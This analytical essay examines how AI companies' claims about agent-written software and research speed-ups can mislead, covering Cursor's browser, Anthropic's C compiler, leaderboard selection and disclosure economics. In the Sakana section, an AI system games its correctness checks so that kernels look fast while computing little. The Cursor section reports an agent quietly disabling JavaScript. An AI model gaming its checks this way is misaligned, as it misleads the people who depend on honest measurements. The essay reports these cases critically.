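This explains part of what embedding-shapes found. At the peak rate Lin later published, about 1,000 commits an hour, the agents would make 100 commits in six minutes. But his explanation doesn't fit the result very well. Suppose one commit in ten breaks the build and each break lasts five commits. The code then contains 0.5 breaks on average. If breaks occur independently, the chance that a given commit compiles is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and 100 failures in a row would be nearly impossible. If each break lasts 50 commits, the average rises to five and the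 chance falls to e^(−5), or 0.7%. Either errors were occurring much more often than in this example, or the agents were taking much longer than a few commits to fix them.

In February, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described the code as "perhaps rarely completely clean", which better matches what outsiders found. It also said that such a system needs a separate branch where an agent regularly repairs a copy of the code before release. Cursor could have avoided most of the embarrassment by doing this in January.

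### The dispute over "from scratch"

A Rust program normally lists its outside libraries in one short file, so programmers checked the list for Cursor's browser almost at once. nindalf found HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, an open-source browser engine, along with QuickJS, an existing program for running JavaScript, and concluded that the browser was Servo "with extra steps".

That was an overstatement. Another commenter pointed out that the list shows what a program imports, but not how much of the work the imports do. The commenter thought the browser used Servo's code for breaking up HTML, matching CSS rules to parts of a page and some basic data structures, but that the agents had written most of the layout engine. The developer of Taffy, a layout library, confirmed that the browser used Taffy for two modern layout methods. He said the code for the older methods looked custom and similar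 to Servo's, though he had not compared them closely.

Truell's claim about JavaScript was the weakest. Lin said the agents were developing their own JavaScript engine from a copy of his personal parser project, so even this part was not written from scratch. When nindalf challenged Lin to run a standard browser test, another user ran it and posted a result showing that no JavaScript had run. Lin later confirmed to Willison that an agent had turned JavaScript off while the engine was unfinished. QuickJS was included because an agent did not wait for the others to finish their engine.

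In the following weeks, Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, agreed that the project should not import some core components and said he had begun removing them. In February he called the imports an oversight in the instructions, which required a browser built from scratch but did not specify which libraries that ruled out. A later run corrected the oversight with an explicit list.

A browser engineer who replied to Lin had a more serious objection. He had read the design for the loop that draws each page, and he thought it made no sense under the web's published standards and could never grow into a real browser. Lin partly agreed in his February article. He wrote that the first version, a simple browser without JavaScript, had ended up with an architecture that was "unfit to evolve into a full browser", and he blamed the initial specification.

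By then Lin had published most of what a reader would want to know except the cost, reporting only that Cursor had used "trillions of tokens". But many people who saw Truell's post probably did not read a long engineering article published three weeks later. Goldman's Fortune article, published a week after embedding-shapes' test, described the browser as buggy and incomplete but did not mention the failed builds or the imported libraries.

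Lin told Willison that Cursor built the browser only to study the harness and never intended anyone to use it. If so, the project did reasonably well, because the agents kept working for a week and produced a program that ran after repairs. But readers judged it as a browser because Truell had announced it as one.

### One person, one agent, 20,000 lines

embedding-shapes was annoyed enough to try building a browser too. Working for three days with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, embedding-shapes produced about 20,000 lines of Rust, according to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. By then Willison put Cursor's browser at around 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The smaller browser imported no Rust libraries at all, although it relied on the operating system to draw images and text.

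Willison downloaded the finished 1 MB browser and opened his own site in it. Everything was in the right place, but one image was missing. He had expected a browser to require an elaborate system of agents and millions of lines of code, but he changed his mind.

This isn't a controlled comparison. Cursor was attempting a much larger share of what browsers do, and embedding-shapes steered the agent throughout, whereas nobody could steer Cursor's agents once a run had started. Still, the small browser suggests that the number of lines is a poor measure of achievement. Agents produce lines easily, and 2,000 agents with no fixed stopping point will produce a great many.

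### Anthropic's C compiler

On February 5, Anthropic published a much better account of a similarly ambitious project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher there, had 16 agents write a compiler for C, the language most operating systems are written in. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions with Opus 4.6. The resulting compiler, 100,000 lines of Rust, could compile Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

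Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it's the wrong one. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. So Carlini had his test harness compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the harness compiled more of the files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

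The agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. (Lin showed Willison a screen on which one of Cursor's machines had reached 12.9 billion tokens in one direction and 514 million in the other after 46 hours, so Cursor must have used far more in total.) Carlini's figure covers API costs but not his own time or the earlier attempts, and he had given the same task to every model in the Claude 4 series. He said that the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 produced compilers that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

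Carlini also published a list of limitations. The compiler had to call GCC for the part of Linux that starts up a PC, because its own version of that code was over 60 KB and the limit was 32 KB. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he had used GCC's in the demonstration video. The programs the compiler produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all its optimizations turned off. He had tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking features that had worked.

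Claude wrote nearly all of the README, the introductory page that comes with the code, and was less cautious. According to *Claude's C Compiler*, the compiler produces finished programs without any outside tools, which seems to conflict with Carlini's list. The page's only paragraph written by a human advises people not to use the code because "None of it has been validated for correctness."

Anthropic released the compiler's source code and its history, but Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) points out that the prompts are missing, and guesses that they specified in detail how the compiler's parts should fit together. Carlini wrote that he had specified some aspects of the design but not how to implement them. Publishing the prompts would show how much of the design came from him.

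### Testing the compiler for errors

Within hours of the release, someone reported that the compiler could not compile the example in its own README, a program that prints "Hello world". The compiler failed to find two standard files on ordinary Fedora and Ubuntu systems. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) cites 288 approving reactions to the report, which was still open on February 8.

That mistake was easy to see. A miscompilation is worse, because the compiler reports success but produces a program that does the wrong thing. The 99% pass rate is weak evidence that the compiler avoids this, since the agents had spent two weeks trying to pass those suites. New tests are better evidence, and two free tools, Csmith and YARPGen, can generate an unlimited number of random C programs to use as tests. When someone tried both on Claude's compiler, it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith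 and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

John Regehr, whose research group made both tools, kept running YARPGen, cut each failure down to a few lines and gave it to Codex to fix (Regehr, 2026). After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool produced no miscompilations. When n random tests all pass, the true failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so the rate for programs like these had probably fallen from one in 7 for Csmith and one in 20 for YARPGen to less than one in 67,000.

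Regehr's result is more informative than the original bug count. He had considered it possible that the agents had fitted the compiler so closely to its tests that it couldn't be repaired for general use. But the 11 bugs were basic. Most were errors in handling C's rules for converting between number types, which a person might make by not reading the language standard closely. He didn't think his group had ever found a bug of this kind in GCC. The testing tools also cover only part of C, so he was sure more bugs remained. He found the compiler impressive at some level, but not even a useful prototype from the point of view of people who work on production compilers.

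Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, also read the code and reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) describes the review as favorable overall.

Carlini's claim that Claude's compiler built a Linux kernel that starts is harder to settle. harshanu.space found that the compiler got through all 2,844 C files in Linux 6.9 without an error, but the linker then failed to join the pieces together, with about 40,784 errors. Both could be right, because Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, while harshanu.space describes using GCC only for the start-up code and the files already written in assembly language. Repeating the build with Carlini's settings would show whether that explains the different results.

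### Why one test found it 737 times slower

Carlini had already disclosed that the compiler produced slow programs, and the outside speed tests measured this weakness. Their results varied widely. harshanu.space timed SQLite, a widely used database program, on 42 operations. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* used a simulator of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* ran eight workloads from a standard benchmark collection. That article is a joke written as revolutionary propaganda, but its measurements appear to be real.

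| Tester | Program | Compared with | Result for Claude's compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| harshanu.space | SQLite | GCC without optimization | 737 times slower |
| Gnanasekaran | Turing machine simulator | GCC without optimization | 12% faster |
| Gnanasekaran | Turing machine simulator | GCC with optimization | 2.76 times slower |
| Chips and Cheese | Eight benchmark programs | GCC | Over 70% loss of performance on average, or more than three times slower |

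The 737-fold slowdown comes almost entirely from one query. SQLite took 2 hours and 6 minutes in total, and about 2 hours and 4 minutes of that (7,432 seconds) went on a single search for rows that do not appear in a second table. The other 41 operations were still roughly 12 times slower than with GCC, taking about two minutes instead of about ten seconds.

harshanu.space explains the slow query by saying that each step took several times longer and that the delays compounded over a billion steps. Delays of this kind don't compound. If every step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take 12 times as long. And the GCC version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, when no ordinary processor core could perform a billion steps in that time. The GCC version must have been using a much shorter method. Claude's compiler may have made a mistake that caused SQLite to choose a slow method and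 still return the right answer, and in that case this is a correctness bug that looks like a speed problem. harshanu.space published the scripts, so someone could find out.

Gnanasekaran found that the compiler's output was faster than GCC's unoptimized output on at least one program, although Carlini himself had written that it was slower.

### Sakana's CUDA kernels

The Japanese company Sakana AI had a worse experience in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer. The system wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that each perform one calculation on Nvidia's chips. Sakana said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, and publicly released a large collection of them.

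People tried Sakana's programs within a day or so. TechCrunch reported that one user had measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI noticed that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which he thought should have made the company stop and think.

Sakana then found that its system had exploited a flaw in the checking code. The system was supposed to write kernels that were fast and gave correct answers, but in some cases it had used the computer's memory to avoid the correctness test. A kernel can pass such a test while calculating very little, and therefore run very fast, if, for example, the place where its answer should go still holds the correct answer from the program it is being compared with.

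Sakana acknowledged the exploit within days, apologized, credited the outsiders, and said that it had strengthened its checks and would revise the paper. This was better than Cursor's first response because Sakana named the cause and said it was no longer confident in its own numbers. But it should have been suspicious earlier. Engineers at Nvidia and elsewhere have spent years making common operations fast, so a hundredfold improvement was more likely to be a measurement error than a real speedup.

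### Programs that outsiders can't read

The companies paid nothing for this testing. Anthropic got an expert's examination of its compiler and 11 published bug fixes, and Sakana learned, before it had built much on its results, that they were wrong. The companies also had to put up with some ridicule, and with critics like nindalf who were partly mistaken.

Cursor's January article also described two projects in its own private code, which drew much less criticism. In one, agents replaced the framework behind Cursor's interface, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000, though Lin noted that the work still needed careful review. In the other, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster. With no public code to run, embedding-shapes did not discuss either project.

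OpenAI's account of an internal product has the same limitation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team spent five months building the product without writing any code by hand. Codex produced about a million lines, including tests and documentation. Lopopolo estimated that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to do it by hand, but did not explain how he got this figure. OpenAI did not name the product in the article or release its code, and Lopopolo gave no figures for cost, defects or outages.

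He reported roughly 1,500 merged changes over five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. If he meant working days, of which there are about 108 in five months, this implies an average of four engineers. The team grew from three to seven, so his figures are consistent with each other, though they don't measure the quality of the changes.

Parts of the account are credible because they are unflattering. Progress was slower than expected at first. One long file of instructions failed because the agents missed important rules and nobody kept it up to date. The engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what Lopopolo called "AI slop", until they gave most of that work to agents too. He wrote that the team did not know whether the design would stay coherent over several years.

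The product also had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside, more than Cursor's browser had. Their continued use suggests that the program at least compiled. Most readers will be more interested in the claimed tenfold saving of time, but only OpenAI, which sells Codex, has the records behind that claim.

Outsiders can check only part of what has been reported about GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent. Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer, who did most of the work with support from a team, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Copilot's customers can notice if the new version crashes or slows down, but they can't see the bill, how much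 time the rest of the team spent or how many attempts failed.

GitHub's figure comes to about 15 cents a line, which is roughly in line with two public projects, Bun at 16 cents and Anthropic's compiler at 20, so it is believable as the price of the tokens. The figure of a year or two can't be checked in the same way, because no team has done the same rewrite by hand.

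## How accurate statements can mislead

GitHub's estimate of a year or two may well be right, but an accurate figure can still mislead readers. DeepSeek's $5.576 million did so when people repeated it without saying which costs it covered. Accurate statements about things other than cost can mislead too.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose a company makes 27 versions of a model, all equally good, and enters each in a contest whose scores depend partly on luck. It publishes the highest score and drops the other 26 versions. The published score is real, but it overstates how good the model is, because the company picked the luckiest of 27 results.

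Statisticians can work out how much too high. Assume that the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write φ(x) for the height of the curve at x standard deviations above the mean, and Φ(x) for the chance that a single score falls below that point. All 27 scores fall below x with probability Φ(x)^27, and the expected value of the highest is

∫ x · 27 · φ(x) · Φ(x)^26 dx ≈ 2.0.

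The best score from 27 identical entries will, on average, be about two standard deviations above the model's true score. If the standard deviation due to chance is five points, the best score will be about ten points too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this kind of testing on Chatbot Arena, then the most closely watched ranking of language models. Visitors to the site type a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). The site also let companies enter several unreleased versions at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images.

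| Company | Private entries on the main leaderboard | Expected gain from luck, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 4 | 1.0 |
| Google | 10 | 1.5 |
| Meta | 27 | 2.0 |

Researchers at Cohere, which competes with Meta and made four private entries itself, helped write the paper. Four private entries bring half the benefit of 27, so a company doesn't need Meta's resources to gain from making them.

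The calculation gives the gain for identical entries, and Meta's were presumably not identical. Some of the spread in their scores would have come from real differences in quality, and choosing the best version of a product is a good use of testing. Only the part due to luck is misleading, and it would disappear if the site rated the winner using only votes cast after the company had made its choice.

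In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operator, LMArena (later renamed Arena), thanked the authors, promised improvements and disputed several facts. For example, the paper had put open-source models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, while LMArena counted open models at 40.9%. A gap that wide probably comes from different definitions of "open", since many companies release a model's weights but not its training data. The correction weakens the paper's claim that the leaderboard favored closed models, but it doesn't change what happens when a company picks the best of 27 scores.

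Meta's launch post for Llama 4 advertised a second-place rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena and accurately attributed it to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. But the Maverick that people could download was a different version, which came 32nd when the operator tested it. Fresh votes on the experimental version could not have corrected this discrepancy. The operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version to please human voters.

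Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further when he left to start his own company. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder, a news site, portrays him as fed up with Meta by then, so he was hardly neutral, but his remark fits what the launch post had partly disclosed.

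A company can also select its best results by reporting scores from different versions of a model on different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in writing, while another scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in writing. A table that lists 80 for both subjects would contain only true scores but wrongly suggest that a single model achieved both.

### Choosing what to count

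On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. According to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic reported in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

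Montoro noticed that Anthropic had not defined a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also had not said how much of the code went into use without a person reworking it. Two different percentages can both be accurate if they count different code. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code there, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) put Claude's share closer to 50% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's code. Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts also counted.

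The ambiguity remained in June 2026. The Decoder reported then that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, and Anthropic's leaders estimated the share at more than 90% when scripts and experiments were included. If the September figure covers only production code, Claude's share had grown, but if it also covers scripts and experiments, it may be the same "more than 90%" as before.

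The two figures in the filing are also hard to reconcile. Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code in 2024. If people still wrote a tenth of a total 45 times as large, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, although Anthropic says engineers increasingly direct and review. If they wrote only as much by hand as before, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98%. So either "over 90%" considerably understates Claude's share or the two figures count different things.

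Even an exact count would not measure what the code is worth. Engineers who can write only a little code will write the most useful parts first. When code takes less effort to write, they add things that were not worth the trouble before, such as extra tests, trial versions and tools they will use for a single afternoon. These are often worth having, but each is worth less than what came before it. If value grew with the square root of volume, 45 times the code would be worth 6.7 times as much; with the fourth root, it would be worth 2.6 times as much. Nobody knows the actual relationship. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". One of its readers questioned that line.

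Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* had earlier reported that code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2024 level. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to infer from this how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become, but warned that colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. A reply to his post shows why the inference is hard. Suppose that coding takes half of an engineer's time and that every finished result needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, the engineer would gain only half a week for other work, and so could finish at most twice as many results and write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that engineers are writing several times as much code per result, and the amount of code doesn't show whether the results got better.

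The figure then rose from eight to 45 in one quarter. If Anthropic counted the same thing both times, the average engineer's output grew more than fivefold that summer. It seems more likely that agents were writing new kinds of code, or that the count had changed, than that engineers had become five times as useful.

### Grading one's own work

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, on which "led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Anthropic found no area of this work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

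IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Claude models therefore assessed how much of the work Claude had done.

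A small bias in the grader could matter. Suppose Claude really led 18% of the work, and the grader was right about all of that but wrongly promoted one in ten of the remaining tasks. The reported share would be

18% + (10% × 82%) = 26.2%.

The February figure is some evidence against this. If the same grader had been promoting one task in ten all along, it could not have reported less than 1% in February. But by August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and roughly two-thirds of all the work was rated at or above "collaborated" but below "led". With so many cases close to the threshold for "led", a lenient grader has far more chances to err. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by having people grade a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and publishing how often their grades differed from the model's.

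OpenAI's comparable figures, from its November report *Research acceleration* (2026), are also its own estimates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the research tasks that OpenAI thought would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

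OpenAI also broke the results down by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the 25%, and the press used it. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, continues with the words "stumble on core software engineering".

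The breakdown also helps readers tell whether the agents have improved or only the mix of tasks has changed. If a company gives its agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the combined success rate is 52%. If it then gives them three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 65.5%, although the agents have not improved.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably avoid those they expect it to fail. This makes the success rate look better than it would on a random sample of their work. As researchers learn to trust agents with harder tasks, their choices also make the improvement over time look smaller than it is.

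Two months earlier, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (2026) had announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Many readers would take "can" to mean "usually does", but in October, agents finished only about a third of tasks of four to eight hours without help. The two statements are compatible, because agents may succeed more often with direction than without it, and because a system that only sometimes completes such tasks still "can" do them. OpenAI did warn in the same post that overall progress would probably lag behind its measurements.

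### Trusting one's own impression

Companies often report how much time their staff think AI has saved them. These estimates can be sincere and badly wrong.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by about 20%. METR found that the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

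That result is no guide to how agents affect programmers today. It came from a small group using early-2025 tools on code they already knew very well, and the range of uncertainty ran from almost no slowdown to about 40%. The gap between the measurements and the programmers' beliefs is still more relevant, because it concerns people rather than tools. Waiting for a model to answer may feel easier than working, and so seem shorter.

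METR began a second, larger trial later in 2025 and included the new data in its February progress report (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result was statistically clear, and METR thought the true savings were probably larger because the trial had stopped working properly.

A randomized trial of AI requires people to do some of their work without it, and many programmers were no longer willing to do that. Some declined to take part. Others held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. If all tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. But if programmers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, such tasks make up only a third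 of what remains, and the measured saving is about 17%. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any single task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding people up more than in early 2025, but that it could not tell from its data by how much and needed a different design.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but they again rely on people's impressions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR judged that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

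Even an accurate answer would be hard to use, because estimates differ widely on how large a productivity gain it would take to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had also published an estimate that its Mythos model made employees four times as productive, and argued that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was skeptical of both claims, and guessed that the pace would double if people really worked five times as fast.

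### The current evidence on speed-up

The best evidence now comes from outsiders who examine a company's records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about 15 interviews. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used it on most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR asked how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than how much faster people felt they were working.

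METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

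If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is a very large effect for a whole research organization, and it makes the 2025 trial look outdated, but it is far below 45. Research depends on computing power, good ideas and waiting for training runs to finish, and extra code helps with only some of that.

The assessment also showed that one of Anthropic's statements was accurate but not very informative. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR had read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two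 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

A factor of 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company considered it plausible that it had already passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a number is close to an important threshold, it is more useful to give readers the number and its range than to say which side it falls on.

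### What a careful reader can detect

Readers can spot some of these problems in the text. They can see that a company has not defined its unit, as Montoro did with "contribution", or that it has given a limit with no range around it. Phrases such as "experimental chat version" deserve attention, because a company rarely adds a qualification without a reason. Readers can also usually tell whether a time saving was measured or is somebody's impression by looking for a group that did the same work without AI. If the account does not mention one, there probably wasn't one.

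Readers can tell that a company graded its own work only if the company says so. Anthropic did, so outsiders can argue about its 26% figure. By contrast, nobody could have told from OpenAI's early scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Reading a report can reveal that a grader had an interest in the result, but not the size or direction of any error.

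Reporting only the best of many attempts is the hardest kind of misleading statement to detect, because the best of 27 scores looks the same as a score from a single attempt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found Meta's entries by auditing records of the leaderboard's contests, and Meta's own announcement would not have revealed them. Most companies don't say how many versions they tried, including those that tried only one.

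## Why companies hold back

Companies seldom reveal how many versions of a model they tried or how many of their projects failed. Economists have a well-known argument that this silence should hurt the companies, because customers will assume that a company with good news would have shared it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each present a version of the argument. Suppose four companies have models worth $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a customer. Each company can prove its model's worth at no cost, and none can lie. Customers know the four values but not which company has which. If every company stays silent, customers will pay the average, $50, for any of the models. The $80 company can charge more by proving its model's worth. Customers then know that the silent companies have the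 other three models, so they will pay only $40 for any of those. The $60 company now benefits from proving its model's worth too. That lowers the price for the remaining two to $30, so the $40 company does the same. Only the $20 company stays silent, and customers can infer that its model is worth $20.

Economists call this unraveling, and it applies to vague statements as well as silence. In Grossman's example, a seller who can't lie sells boxes of apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" can be read the same way. A suspicious reader would have correctly guessed a figure just under two.

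Most people don't read announcements so suspiciously. If customers keep assuming that a silent company is average, the $40 and $20 companies can both get the $50 price by staying silent. But silence can benefit a company even when every customer reasons perfectly.

### Results that nobody knows about

Unraveling depends on customers knowing that the company has something to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's future earnings. One of Dye's answers, as Smith explains it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

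To see how this works, suppose that a project's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that outsiders think the company has a result to report with probability p. The company will publish a result only if it is better than what outsiders assume when they hear nothing. Call the dividing line x. A silent company may have no result, which has probability 1 − p, and then its expected quality is 1/2. Or it may be hiding a result below x, which has probability px, and then its expected quality is x/2. Outsiders therefore value a silent company at

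[(1 − p)/2 + px · x/2] / [(1 − p) + px].

A company whose result is exactly x gains nothing by either choice, so this value must equal x. Solving for x gives

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Chance that the company has a result (p) | It hides results below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

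As p approaches 1, x falls to 0 and the original argument applies again. When p is small, a company can hide nearly half of all possible results, and outsiders have little reason to suspect it. Companies can therefore most easily hide projects that nobody knew about. If a laboratory abandons an unannounced training run and says nothing, outsiders can't distinguish it from a laboratory that never started one.

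Behemoth is a different case because Meta had announced the model and advertised its scores, so outsiders knew it had results. By this reasoning, Meta should have explained what happened unless the truth was about as bad as people assumed. Smith suggests that when managers clearly have the information, the likelier reason for their silence is that disclosing it would harm them in some way.

### When disclosure has a price

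In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out that the higher the cost of disclosing a result, the better the result has to be before a company will publish it (summarized in Richardson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

In Verrecchia's model, suppose quality again ranges from 0 to 1, disclosure costs c, and everyone knows the company has a result. If companies hide everything below T, a silent company is worth T/2 on average. A company exactly at T does equally well by publishing, which gets it T − c, and by keeping quiet, which gets it T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, companies hide results below 0.2. If c is 0.3, they hide everything below 0.6, including some results that are better than average. That can't happen in Dye's model, where the threshold x is always below the average. Verrecchia's model therefore better explains why laboratories keep quiet about training methods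 that work.

The cost may also fall with time, as Zhu suggests in slides on Verrecchia's paper. If c drops from 0.3 to 0.1, companies will release the results between 0.2 and 0.6 that they had held back. This may partly explain why OpenAI's staff talked about the faults in GPT-4.5's training only after the model was on sale.

Smith adds that a company facing such costs would do better, on average, to commit to never disclosing. If a company never discussed unreleased models, outsiders could infer nothing from its refusal to discuss a bad one. Few AI companies could keep to that rule, because they like to preview models that are going well. After Meta published Behemoth's benchmark scores, for example, people could take a later refusal to comment on the model as a sign of trouble.

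Silence can also be the safer choice when a company is unsure what its audience wants to hear, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes. If a company explained in detail why a model had failed its safety tests, some customers might be reassured that the tests worked, while investors might worry about the next model.

### What companies disclose when someone asks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI companies reveal about their foundation models, which are large, general models that developers can adapt to many uses. This third edition scores one leading model from each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data, computing and money), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards.

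Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven (30%) did, down from 74% in 2024. Its team wrote reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent that often found material people had missed but also returned irrelevant pages. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

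Companies averaged 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. No 2026 edition appears to have come out yet.

The fall of 17 points exaggerates how much individual companies changed, because the 2025 edition dropped some fairly open developers and added four companies that averaged under 22. Nine companies were in both editions:

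| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
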